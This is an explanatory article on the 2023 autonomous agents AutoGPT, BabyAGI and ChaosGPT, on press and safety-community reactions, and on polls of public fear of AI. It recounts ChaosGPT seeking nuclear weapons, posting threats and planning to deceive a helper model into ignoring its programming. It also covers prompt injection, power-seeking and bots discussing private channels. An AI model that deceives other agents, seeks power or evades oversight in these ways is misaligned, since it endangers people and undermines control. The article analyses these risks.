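# Public fear of autonomous AI agents since AutoGPT, and how well non-specialists understand the risks

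## What were AutoGPT and the other autonomous agents of 2023?

AutoGPT is a free program that makes a language model work towards a goal step by step, with little human input. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, put it online on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. Two programs built on the same idea, BabyAGI and AgentGPT, appeared at about the same time, and in April somebody gave a copy of AutoGPT, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. For many people outside the field, these were probably the first examples of AI that acts on its own rather than just answering questions. The programs worked badly, but they started an argument about whether such software was dangerous, and pollsters have asked the public versions of that question ever since.

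### From chatbot to agent

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer text. It calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets a user exchange messages with a model of this kind. After the model answers, it does nothing until the user writes again. If someone asks how to rebook a flight, the chatbot explains how, but the user still has to do the rebooking.

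An AI agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for controlling a computer by typing instructions). Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, told *Fortune* readers that GPT-4 "normally just outputs words" and that the new programs let it take actions across the internet. This is right about the effect but can mislead about the mechanism, because the model inside AutoGPT still only output words. Richards added an agent framework, which is ordinary code around the model that calls it repeatedly, scans each reply for a command, such as an instruction to search the web, and runs that command.

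### The loop

AutoGPT goes through the same cycle until the model issues a command to finish or someone stops the program:

1. The user names the agent, describes its role and types in up to five goals in plain English.
2. The framework puts the goals into a long prompt, together with a list of available commands (search Google, open a web page, write or delete a file, run code, send a tweet and so on) and a fixed form for the reply.
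3. The model fills in the form. It has fields for reasoning, a short plan and a criticism of the model's own work, and at the end a single command.
4. The framework runs the command.
5. The framework saves the reply and the result in memory.
6. The framework builds a new prompt from the goals, the command list and whatever it retrieves from memory, and the cycle resumes at step 3.

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so anything that should influence its next reply must be in the prompt. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. In AutoGPT's standard prompt, the limit for short-term memory was about 4,000 words. The framework saved other material in a store that represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Before each new prompt, it looked up the entries closest to the current situation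 and added them to the prompt.

The makers of LangChain, a free toolkit for linking prompts together, used it to rebuild AutoGPT with only four commands. LangChain's *AutoGPT* gives the full log of one small job from 18 April 2023, which was to write a weather report for San Francisco for that day. The memory was empty at the first prompt, and the model replied with a two-line plan (search for the weather, then write the report) and a search command. The framework ran the search, which returned one clipped line: 54°F, sunny, feels like 66°. Eleven seconds after the first prompt, the framework sent a second that included the earlier reply and the search result. The model answered with a command to write a file and the text to put in it, and the framework saved the file. On the third prompt, the model issued the "finish" command.

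The job took three calls to the model and well under a minute. The report forecast a high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no chance of rain, but none of these were in the search result. The model had written in its self-criticism field that the report needed to be accurate and informative, but no part of the loop compared the report with the search result. The error hardly matters in a weather report, and a person reading along might have caught it.

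By default, AutoGPT paused for the user's approval before running commands. According to the project's instructions from April 2023, preserved on the public index of Python software as PyPI's *Auto-GPT*, the user typed "y" to allow one command, "y" and a number to allow several in a row, or "n" to quit, and could also send the model a comment. Adding one word to the start-up command turned on continuous mode, in which the program carried out every command without asking. The developers marked this mode with a skull, recommended against it, and warned that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not normally allow. The user could stop it by pressing Ctrl and C. A later AutoGPT user guide repeats the warning and describes two restraints, an optional cap on the number of steps and a default rule that confines the agent to files in a single folder.

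AutoGPT's developers advised people not to use the fully autonomous mode that made it famous. That advice is easy to overinterpret, because a user who approves fifty commands at once isn't supervising the agent much either.

### Where the programs came from and how fast they spread

Richards runs Significant Gravitas, a company that tries to apply video game techniques to other fields. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital in Seattle, created BabyAGI. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" to write business plans and marketing copy, and he told Kahn that he wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He shared a prototype on Twitter on 28 March 2023, two days before Richards's upload, and a friend named it BabyAGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person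 can. Nakajima wrote in his posted notes that he did not mean to imply he had built one. The published program was 140 lines long, including 35 lines that were blank or comments.

BabyAGI's loop differs slightly from AutoGPT's. According to a copy of its instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the program takes the first task from a list, sends it to the model, and stores the answer. It then has the model add new tasks and reorder the list to suit the overall objective. Kahn points out that Nakajima's first version did not take any actions. Given a task such as "email ten customers", it would have produced text about emailing them without sending anything. Other developers, including the LangChain team, soon connected it to tools.

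To run AutoGPT, users had to download code, start it from a command line and open a paid account with OpenAI. AgentGPT was easier to use because it ran in a web browser with nothing to install, which Inc42's *AgentGPT Explained* calls its main difference from AutoGPT. According to TechTarget's *What is AgentGPT?*, Reworkd, a San Francisco start-up with three founders, launched it in April 2023. Reworkd's first release notes, preserved in NewReleases' *github reworkd/AgentGPT v.0.1.0-beta*, listed web browsing, long-term memory and interaction with websites as features still in development. A layperson who tried AgentGPT in its first weeks probably watched a model write plans and carry out very little of them. One of the founders, Srijan Subedi, later wrote on Product Hunt that AgentGPT reached a million users within a few months. The company has since moved on to software that collects data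 from websites.

People usually measure AutoGPT's popularity by its GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) recorded 2,104 stars on 2 April, of which 1,509 had arrived that day. The next day it was the top trending project on the site, and by 12 April it had more than 33,000 stars, according to the internet-culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* put the total at 187,900 on 1 November 2026, the 40th highest on GitHub. These are very large numbers for a piece of software, but people can star a program without running it, and GitHub's users are mostly programmers. The counts are good evidence that developers were excited about AutoGPT in April 2023, but almost no evidence of what anyone else thought.

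### What happened when people tried them

Reviewers were mostly disappointed. Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, and it did not find the right one. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* thought it "might be too autonomous to be useful", because it never prompted users to say what they wanted and gave them little chance to correct it midway, though he expected such tools to improve with better models. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found BabyAGI of limited use beyond making lists. Some users did get working code from it, but only with a lot of guidance and trial and error.

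The most common complaint was that AutoGPT got stuck repeating subtasks it had already done. Developers blamed its memory, since the model has no record of a finished step unless the next prompt includes one. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, likewise blamed the finite context window for the way these agents could "go off the rails". *Motherboard* described AutoGPT as "learning from its mistakes" in an early article quoted by Know Your Meme, but the model itself did not change. It only received a longer prompt, which sometimes included the mistake.

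Errors also compound over a chain of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and mistakes are never corrected, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, ten steps succeed about 60% of the time and a hundred steps about 0.6% of the time. Real agents sometimes recover from an error, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it explains how a model could be impressive in a chat window and still fail badly at a task that takes several hours.

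Each step also cost money. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output, and AutoGPT sent the whole prompt again at each step. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens and a reply of 500, a step cost 15 cents, so a hundred steps cost $15 even if they achieved nothing. The developers were open about these problems. In their instructions, they called AutoGPT "just an experiment", conceded that it might do poorly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

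By late 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies have built them into web browsers, operating systems and customer service. Their basic design is still that of 2023, a model in a loop with tools and a memory, but the models are far better and the software around them has improved. Agents still make mistakes, but people can no longer reassure themselves, as they could in 2023, that agents don't work.

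### Three kinds of danger

Kahn's April 2023 article describes most of the dangers that people have argued about since. One is misuse, meaning harm that people cause deliberately with AI. Because the programs could write and run code, a criminal might use them for fraud or cyberattacks, or to spread false stories on social media. Another is ordinary accidents. A careless user might find that the agent had bought something or made an appointment that nobody wanted. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill, but he also found it easy to imagine scenarios in which such systems "would be difficult to control".

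Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can readily stop. An AutoGPT agent that loops all night and runs up charges acts against its owner's wishes, but this isn't loss of control because the owner can stop it by pressing two keys.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle lead to this, and people easily confuse the two. ChaosGPT looked to many like a machine out of control, although it was pursuing the goal its user had typed in. If researchers ask only whether AI threatens humanity, the result will combine both fears in one number.

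### How to read a poll

Most evidence about the views of non-specialists, people who do not work on or study AI professionally, comes from surveys, which find respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits people at random from the whole population, for example by drawing home addresses from a national list. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who are often paid small amounts. Pollsters then weight the answers from both kinds of panel so that the sample resembles the population. If 60% of the respondents have a degree but only 35% of adults do, each graduate counts as 0.58 of a person (35 divided by 60) and each non-graduate as 1.63 (65 divided by 40). Opt-in panels depend much more heavily on weighting, which can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who sign up to answer questions online may well be more at ease with technology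 than others of the same age, sex and education, which could skew a poll about AI.

The margin of error expresses how far a poll result might differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an even split, that is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 10 for a subgroup of 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. A change between two polls of 1,000 people each has to exceed roughly 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and weighting usually raises these figures somewhat. Opt-in polls often report a margin of error too, but theirs assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. Neither margin covers the effect of question wording, which can shift an answer by much more than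 3 points.

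## Why did AutoGPT and ChaosGPT cause alarm?

The best-known cause of alarm was a YouTube video about 25 minutes long, "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". An anonymous user posted it on 5 April 2023, six days after Richards put AutoGPT online. It showed a copy of AutoGPT trying to destroy humanity, and drew over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. The program only ran some Google searches and posted a few times on Twitter. People who agreed on these facts still disagreed about whether to be frightened, mostly because they expected different things of later programs.

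### What ChaosGPT did

The user described the agent's role as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported, and gave it five goals:

1. Destroy humanity.
2. Establish global dominance.
3. Cause chaos and destruction.
4. Control humanity through manipulation.
5. Attain immortality.

The user gave the AI a motive for each goal. In a copy posted in the *ChaosGPT* thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the third goal includes the line that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction", so the user had in effect written a villain's part for the model to continue.

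The user then turned on AutoGPT's unattended continuous mode. The program displayed its standard warning with a yes-or-no prompt, and the user typed "y", according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, the model then wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and the program searched Google for them. The model picked out the Tsar Bomba from a news article. This Soviet nuclear bomb, tested in 1961, is the most powerful ever detonated. The model then proposed a tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

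AutoGPT could also start a second language model as a helper and give it a task. ChaosGPT started one and asked it to research deadly weapons, and the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model then wrote a plan to deceive the helper and tell it to ignore its programming. This also failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. News reports accurately described this as an attempt to recruit other AIs, but that sounds more significant than it was, because the helper was another OpenAI model that ChaosGPT had just started. The helper's refusal probably came from OpenAI's safety training.

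According to The Decoder, the log also contained reasoning that the program, whose goal was to destroy humanity, would need more power before it could have such a weapon, that manipulating people was the best way to get that power, and that it should do this within the law.

ChaosGPT's Twitter account posted twice on 5 April. In one tweet, it asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba. In the other, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. The tweets received about 160 and 400 likes, respectively, in a week. When Vice published its report, the account had 19 followers and the program had achieved nothing beyond these two tweets. A few more tweets followed, including appeals to internet personalities starting on 9 April, and members of the OpenAI forum later mentioned that Twitter had banned the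 account.

Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT ran on. The Decoder named GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. A developer on the forum thought it was mostly GPT-4, with helpers running on GPT-3.5, which fits Vice's description of the helper. The user's note under the video mentioned only OpenAI's official API, the paid service through which other programs send prompts to OpenAI's models. GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 helpers seems more likely. Either way, the model ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped it by closing one account.

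### How the press told the story

Many reporters joked about ChaosGPT, though with some unease. When someone posted the ChaosGPT video in AutoGPT's chat group with the comment "This is not funny", Vice's writer disagreed, at least for now. The Decoder joked that anyone still reading could assume the program had not yet succeeded in destroying humanity. Futurism made a similar joke, and IFLScience's *An AI program is currently trying to destroy humanity* opened with mock regret at having to break the news.

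Other outlets reported the same events in more alarmed terms. Republic World, an Indian news site, wrote of "nefarious plans" and "horrifying goals". Fox News called the bot's commitment to its task "more than a little unsettling", but conceded near the end that the bot's plans had gone no further than a few tweets.

Several of these reports contained errors that would have made the program seem more formidable. Fox News and Republic World, which took its description from the *New York Post*, both attributed AutoGPT to OpenAI, though an independent developer had written it. IFLScience called AutoGPT a large language model, though it was only a program that used one. Fox News also reported that "the bot warned" the user to proceed at his or her own risk, but this was a fixed message that AutoGPT's developers had included for anyone who used continuous mode. The headline of Inquirer Technology's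 *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) presented a goal that the user had typed in as the software's own wish. A reader who relied on these accounts could easily have concluded that OpenAI had released a machine with bad intentions.

The business and technology press was more interested in agents generally. Kahn asked in his *Fortune* headline whether readers should be scared of BabyAGI, above a photograph of an infant in a devil costume. His article was calmer. He wrote that BabyAGI was "not Skynet in diapers", referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, though Etzioni told him that the development of such programs "merits careful assessment".

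VentureBeat told its readers to buckle up and quoted people on both sides. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chip company Nvidia, considered AutoGPT only "a fun experiment" and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were heavily cherry-picked. Daniel Jeffries, formerly of the AI company Stability AI, estimated that AutoGPT's reasoning failed 15% to 30% of the time, and expected people to tolerate errors less as agents became more autonomous. If he meant that 15% to 30% of individual steps failed, a ten-step task would succeed about 3% to 20% of the time.

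### How safety writers read it

People who already worried about advanced AI mostly agreed that ChaosGPT itself was harmless. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that the program lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. The center was concerned that agents reduce human oversight of what an AI does, and that a single person can misuse a capable one. That June, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the center's director Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers or survive and spread, but also a glimpse of what more advanced rogue AIs might do in the near future. The paper also said that the project had bypassed the model's safety filters. This may overstate the skill involved, since the published accounts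 describe nothing more technical than giving the program a role and five goals.

Seth Herd, who writes about aligning AI agents, or making them pursue the goals people intend, had a more personal reaction. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, he wrote that his head was spinning and he was short on sleep "from fear and excitement". He had thought about the dangers of AI before, but reading ChaosGPT's log gave him his "very first visceral fear" of an AI destroying humanity. He described the log as the thoughts of something working out how to kill the reader. He also predicted that watching agents think would shift public opinion, and urged his colleagues to prepare for more scares.

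A member of the OpenAI forum gave a less alarming explanation of the same log. He suggested that ChaosGPT was making all the classic villain's mistakes, perhaps because the model had learned from a great deal of text about villains in films and cartoons. This is plausible, given how a language model works and what the user had asked for, and it makes the log weak evidence that the model had any hostile aim of its own. But a model that imitates a fictional villain can still hurt people if a framework carries out its plans. ChaosGPT was harmless because its plans were bad and it had few tools.

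Some writers thought such agents made AI safer. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that a language agent keeps its goals in plain words that a person can read, which makes its behaviour easier to predict than that of a system whose goals are hidden in its internal numbers. Herd partly agreed, and expected that reading an agent's reasoning in English would make the agent much easier to understand. The argument holds only if the agent's actions match its written reasoning and somebody reads that reasoning. LangChain's weather agent wrote that its report should be accurate and then made up the temperatures, and continuous mode is designed to let an agent run without anyone having to read its reasoning.

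### The arguments for alarm, then and now

Sceptics had often asked why an AI would ever try to destroy humanity, and ChaosGPT tried because somebody told it to. The Center for AI Safety connected this with the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take an action alone, the least careful of them decides whether it happens. If *N* people have access to a dangerous agent and each has an independent probability *q* of giving it a destructive goal, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. VentureBeat reported that AgentGPT had over 280,000 users after nine days. If each of them had a one in 100,000 chance of giving an agent a destructive goal, the probability that at least one would do so is about 94%. Herd, who believed that defence is harder than offence, concluded that the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, including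 breaking all encryption.

Developers on the OpenAI forum replied that having access to an agent doesn't make someone able to do harm. One said that most critical systems have passwords and that the program had no advantage over an ordinary hacker, so it was closer to a troll. Another recalled that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 at hacking and found it less efficient than a human professional. The one frightened participant asked what would happen with GPT-5, which was a good question because the reassurance applied only to the models of 2023. Today's agents can handle long software tasks, and breaking into a computer is largely a software task. The remaining protection is that companies train their models to refuse such requests and can close the accounts of people who make them. Neither measure helps much with models that anyone can download, alter and run at home.

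A second worry was that agents could act without anyone checking each step. That May, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, described how AI systems that act in the world "without humans in the loop" to check that their actions are acceptable could cause a catastrophe. One reply was that people could keep checking. AutoGPT asked for approval by default, and Adam Watkins, one of AgentGPT's founders, told VentureBeat that his team would log everything the agents did and let users confirm actions before they happened.

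This reply is less convincing now. AutoGPT's developers had marked unattended running with a skull, but three years later it was a selling point. OpenClaw, the agent whose rise most resembles AutoGPT's, is a free program by Peter Steinberger that people instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes it managing calendars, sorting email, running scripts and browsing the web, and reports that it gained 25,000 GitHub stars in a single day in early 2026. The title of Goldman (2026), *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes the appeal of such agents, but people who are asleep can't approve anything. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes Gas Town, an experimental system from the same winter. It runs dozens of coding agents at once and has them monitor one another, so software does much of the checking as well.

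Unattended agents also make the first problem worse, because people other than the owner can supply the goal. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. He called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Few people in 2023 discussed this danger in connection with ChaosGPT, whose user had openly supplied the bad instructions.

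AI theorists had long been more worried about goals that sound harmless. Vice contrasted ChaosGPT with the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources and kills everyone as a side effect. The reasoning is that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the program off. A program that searches for effective plans will therefore tend to make plans to get these advantages, even if its user never mentioned them. If this is right, a sufficiently capable agent asked to organise a conference could be as dangerous as one given ChaosGPT's five goals.

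ChaosGPT is poor evidence for this argument. Its log does show a shift from seeking a weapon to seeking power first, but the user had already called it power-hungry and listed global dominance among its goals. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited a more relevant study, in which language models playing text-based games often behaved in power-seeking or deceptive ways. On the other side, people pointed out that a language model usually understands what an instruction means. One user who asked an agent for paperclips reportedly found that it had turned to reading about AI alignment, presumably because so much of the writing about paperclips and AI concerns this danger. Herd, looking back after companies had begun training models specifically for step-by-step reasoning, thought these agents' biggest advantage was that their makers train them to follow instructions as intended.

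That advantage is real, but it does not make agents reliable. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, publicly described trouble with her own OpenClaw agent. According to Goldman, she admitted that she was not immune to overconfidence about such programs. If a specialist misjudges how far to trust an agent with an ordinary job, people with less experience probably will too. Her mishap is very different from the paperclip story, though. It shows that an agent can go wrong even with a sensible goal, but it is little evidence about whether capable agents would seek power.

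Most of the reassurance offered in 2023 depended on the programs being weak, and the last argument for alarm was that this weakness was temporary. Herd wrote that ChaosGPT was "too stupid to get very far", but that every improvement in the models and in the code around them would make its successors smarter. He expected an internet full of such bots within a year. Fan and other sceptics were right about the programs that existed at the time. O'Reilly recalls that people gave up on AutoGPT once they had seen the loops, errors and costs, and Herd later conceded that progress had been slower than he expected. He said this was mainly because models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed until companies trained them for it, and because agents struggled to read web pages until they could process images of them.

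The sceptics were right for a year or two before Herd was proved right. By February 2026, according to Axios, a series of striking demonstrations had convinced enthusiasts that agents could now do real tasks. Axios added that agents could still do little in the physical world but plenty on the internet, which is enough for many ambitious projects.

Some safety writers welcomed AutoGPT because it was weak. They reasoned that developers would eventually turn language models into agents, so it was better to start early. Agents would then improve gradually, and people would see smaller failures before large ones. If developers waited, models might become much more capable while being used only to answer questions, until somebody ran one in a loop and suddenly produced a very capable agent. Critics objected that nobody had seriously tried to dissuade developers, so the claim that agents were inevitable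 rested mainly on AutoGPT's existence.

Agents did improve gradually, so that part of the hope came true, but it is harder to say whether people learned much from the early failures. In January 2026, thousands of OpenClaw agents began posting on Moltbook, a social network for bots, where they debated their own existence and founded a religion. Karpathy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Welcome to Moltbook*, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" is a sudden, self-accelerating rise in AI's abilities) and noted that the bots were even discussing how to speak privately. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, judged that the bots had mostly been role-playing "this time" and asked what would happen when they weren't. Hendrycks and his colleagues had said nearly the same of ChaosGPT in 2023. People may become more careful after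 a warning that ends harmlessly, but they may also conclude that the next one will be harmless too.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Fox News and Republic World both ended their reports on ChaosGPT with a much more serious document, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. When Kahn (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, according to a copy the institute made that day.

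The letter is dated 22 March, eight days before Richards uploaded AutoGPT, so it was not a response to AutoGPT, and it does not mention agents. It asks whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them, alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The pause would not have affected AutoGPT or ChaosGPT, because it covered the training of more powerful models and Richards had not trained a model. AutoGPT showed that a system's abilities could grow without the kind of training that the letter proposed to stop, which may be part of why it unsettled people who had just signed.

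AutoGPT soon entered the political debate. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in May that AutoGPT, with its access to the internet and ability to write code, "may well have drastic and difficult to predict security consequences". Time published his testimony as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*. He traced AutoGPT to OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, but it called OpenAI's models directly and did not need the plugins. His warning was about criminals, so it concerned misuse more than loss of control.

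On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were harder to dismiss than an anonymous YouTube user. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leaders from Meta. The statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction, so it could be signed both by people who feared a terrorist with a capable agent and by people who feared an agent that nobody could stop. This made it easier to gather signatures, but we can't tell from the statement which of these dangers the signatories had in mind.

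*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and other senior scientists published in October 2023, warned that companies were working to develop autonomous AI that could pursue goals and act in the world, and that this could amplify existing risks and create new ones. Malicious people might deliberately give such systems harmful goals, or the systems might end up with undesirable goals that nobody intended. ChaosGPT had illustrated only the deliberate kind, but the scientists warned that people might be unable to keep the systems in check in either case.

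### Whose fear was it?

Almost everyone in this account is a developer, a journalist or someone who works on AI safety, and each group had reasons to pay attention that most people did not share. Safety writers had expected something like AutoGPT and saw it as confirmation. A bot with a plan to destroy humanity gave journalists a very good story. Many developers weren't afraid at all. Participants in the OpenAI thread compared ChaosGPT to a character from *South Park*, called it clickbait and joked about welcoming their AI overlords. A later post in the *ChaosGPT* thread describes with delight a news feed "blowing up" with stories about agents.

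A newcomer expressed the clearest fear in that thread, begging for ChaosGPT to be shut down at once, however small its chance of success. The newcomer suspected that the program's interest in the Tsar Bomba was a trick to seem harmless, and now supported the six-month pause after not supporting it before. An alarmed member of the public might react this way, but this is only one person, who was already reading a forum for developers.

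Republic World reported that "chaos ensued on social media", but the article's only evidence was one sceptical-sounding tweet and ChaosGPT's own posts. The audience was also relatively small. The video had 119,000 views in its first week, while ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, a figure from the same Fox News report. Some of the views must have come from people who watched twice or gave up after a minute. News coverage reached many more people than the video, but nobody measured what they thought of it.

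Most people could not easily have formed a view from experience either, since AutoGPT and BabyAGI were out of reach of the average ChatGPT user, according to VentureBeat. Even Nicola Bianzino, chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, admitted to not yet understanding the details of how AutoGPT worked. Herd's prediction that watching agents think would change public opinion was hard to test in 2023 because few people had watched one. The Center for AI Safety was more confident of public support. Its press release said the extinction statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", based on one recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

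## Was the wider public afraid in 2023, and why did polls disagree?

That 61% came from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023. Other pollsters that year got results from 4% to 76% when they asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, mostly because they asked in different ways. About half or more expressed concern when a pollster raised the subject, but far fewer said they worried about AI in daily life, and hardly anyone named it as the country's main problem. Nobody seems to have asked people about AutoGPT in particular, so how they felt about it is unknown.

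### Did any poll ask about AutoGPT or agents?

No poll question about AutoGPT or other AI agents has come to light. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue the research group updated until January 2024, covers 45 surveys, most of them from 2023. None of the questions it lists mentions AutoGPT, BabyAGI, ChaosGPT or AI agents. The catalogue covers only the United States, lists only some of the questions from many surveys, and lists none for seven surveys from September and October 2023, so it may have missed one. But the compiler would probably have noticed a question about AutoGPT from April or May, when the program was famous among developers.

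Pollsters had a good reason not to ask about AutoGPT. A week before it appeared, Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* reported that 62% of 1,327 American adults had heard little or nothing about ChatGPT, and that 84% had never created an account. Far fewer people can have known about AutoGPT, which ran from a command line, so most answers about it would have been guesses. In August, according to AI Impacts, YouGov asked what kinds of AI first came to mind, and the most common answers were robots (20%), text generation tools (13%), chatbots (10%) and virtual assistants (9%).

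The poll questions closest to the subject of autonomous agents were about control. In August, Morning Consult asked for Axios whether AI would reach a point after which humans could not take back control of it, and 21% answered "yes, definitely" and 44% "yes, probably". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control. These answers show that many people found loss of control believable, but not what kind of AI they had in mind. Someone thinking of a film robot could have given the same answer as someone who had watched AutoGPT run.

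### The polls on AI as a threat to humanity

The best baseline from before ChatGPT is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (questionnaire and results in *Appendix B*, Centre for the Governance of AI). Zhang and Dafoe asked people to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and to predict the long-run result for humanity. About 12% expected it to be "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction", 22% bad on balance, 27% good, and 21% more or less neutral, while 18% did not know.

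They also asked each respondent about five of 15 global risks. About 28% thought it at least 60% likely that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years, compared with 62% for large cyber attacks and 63% for major natural disasters. Of the 15 risks, only synthetic biology scored lower than AI.

In 2023 pollsters asked blunter questions. Monmouth University (2023) polled people by telephone in January, before GPT-4 and AutoGPT came out. YouGov, which polls an opt-in panel, asked about human extinction twice in April. Later that month, Elsey and Moss, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), reworked YouGov's questions for the research group Rethink Priorities because they questioned what the answers meant. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) made a May poll famous.

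In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, paid YouGov to survey voters and announced the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Pew Research Center (2023) ran by far the largest survey on a probability panel, but it asked about daily life, not human survival.

| Pollster | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Question | Result |
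|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 26–30 January | 805 adults, random sample, by phone | How worried are you that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 55% very or somewhat worried, 44% not |
| YouGov | early April | 20,810 adults, online | How concerned are you, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
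| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Almost the same question, alongside eight other causes | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Elsey and Moss | April | 2,444 adults, online | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and in the next 50? | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May | 4,415 adults, online | Do you agree that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future"? | 61% agree, 22% disagree, 17% unsure |
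| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters, online | How concerned are you about a "threat to the existence of the human race"? | 76% at least somewhat concerned |
| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August | 11,201 adults, probability panel | Does the increased use of AI "in daily life" make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited, 36% equally |

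Monmouth's poll is especially useful because the university had asked the same question in 2015. Between then and 2023, the share of people worried about humanity's existence rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. The margin of error in 2023 was 5.7 points, so the 11-point rise is probably real. Answers about jobs, quality of life and whether AI would do more harm than good barely changed. The fear for humanity's existence had grown before AutoGPT was released, although ChatGPT was already two months old.

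### Why the results are so far apart

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when. Even similar questions can get very different answers.

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| AI as the greatest threat | 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat (Morning Consult, 2017) | 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction (Elsey and Moss, April 2023) |
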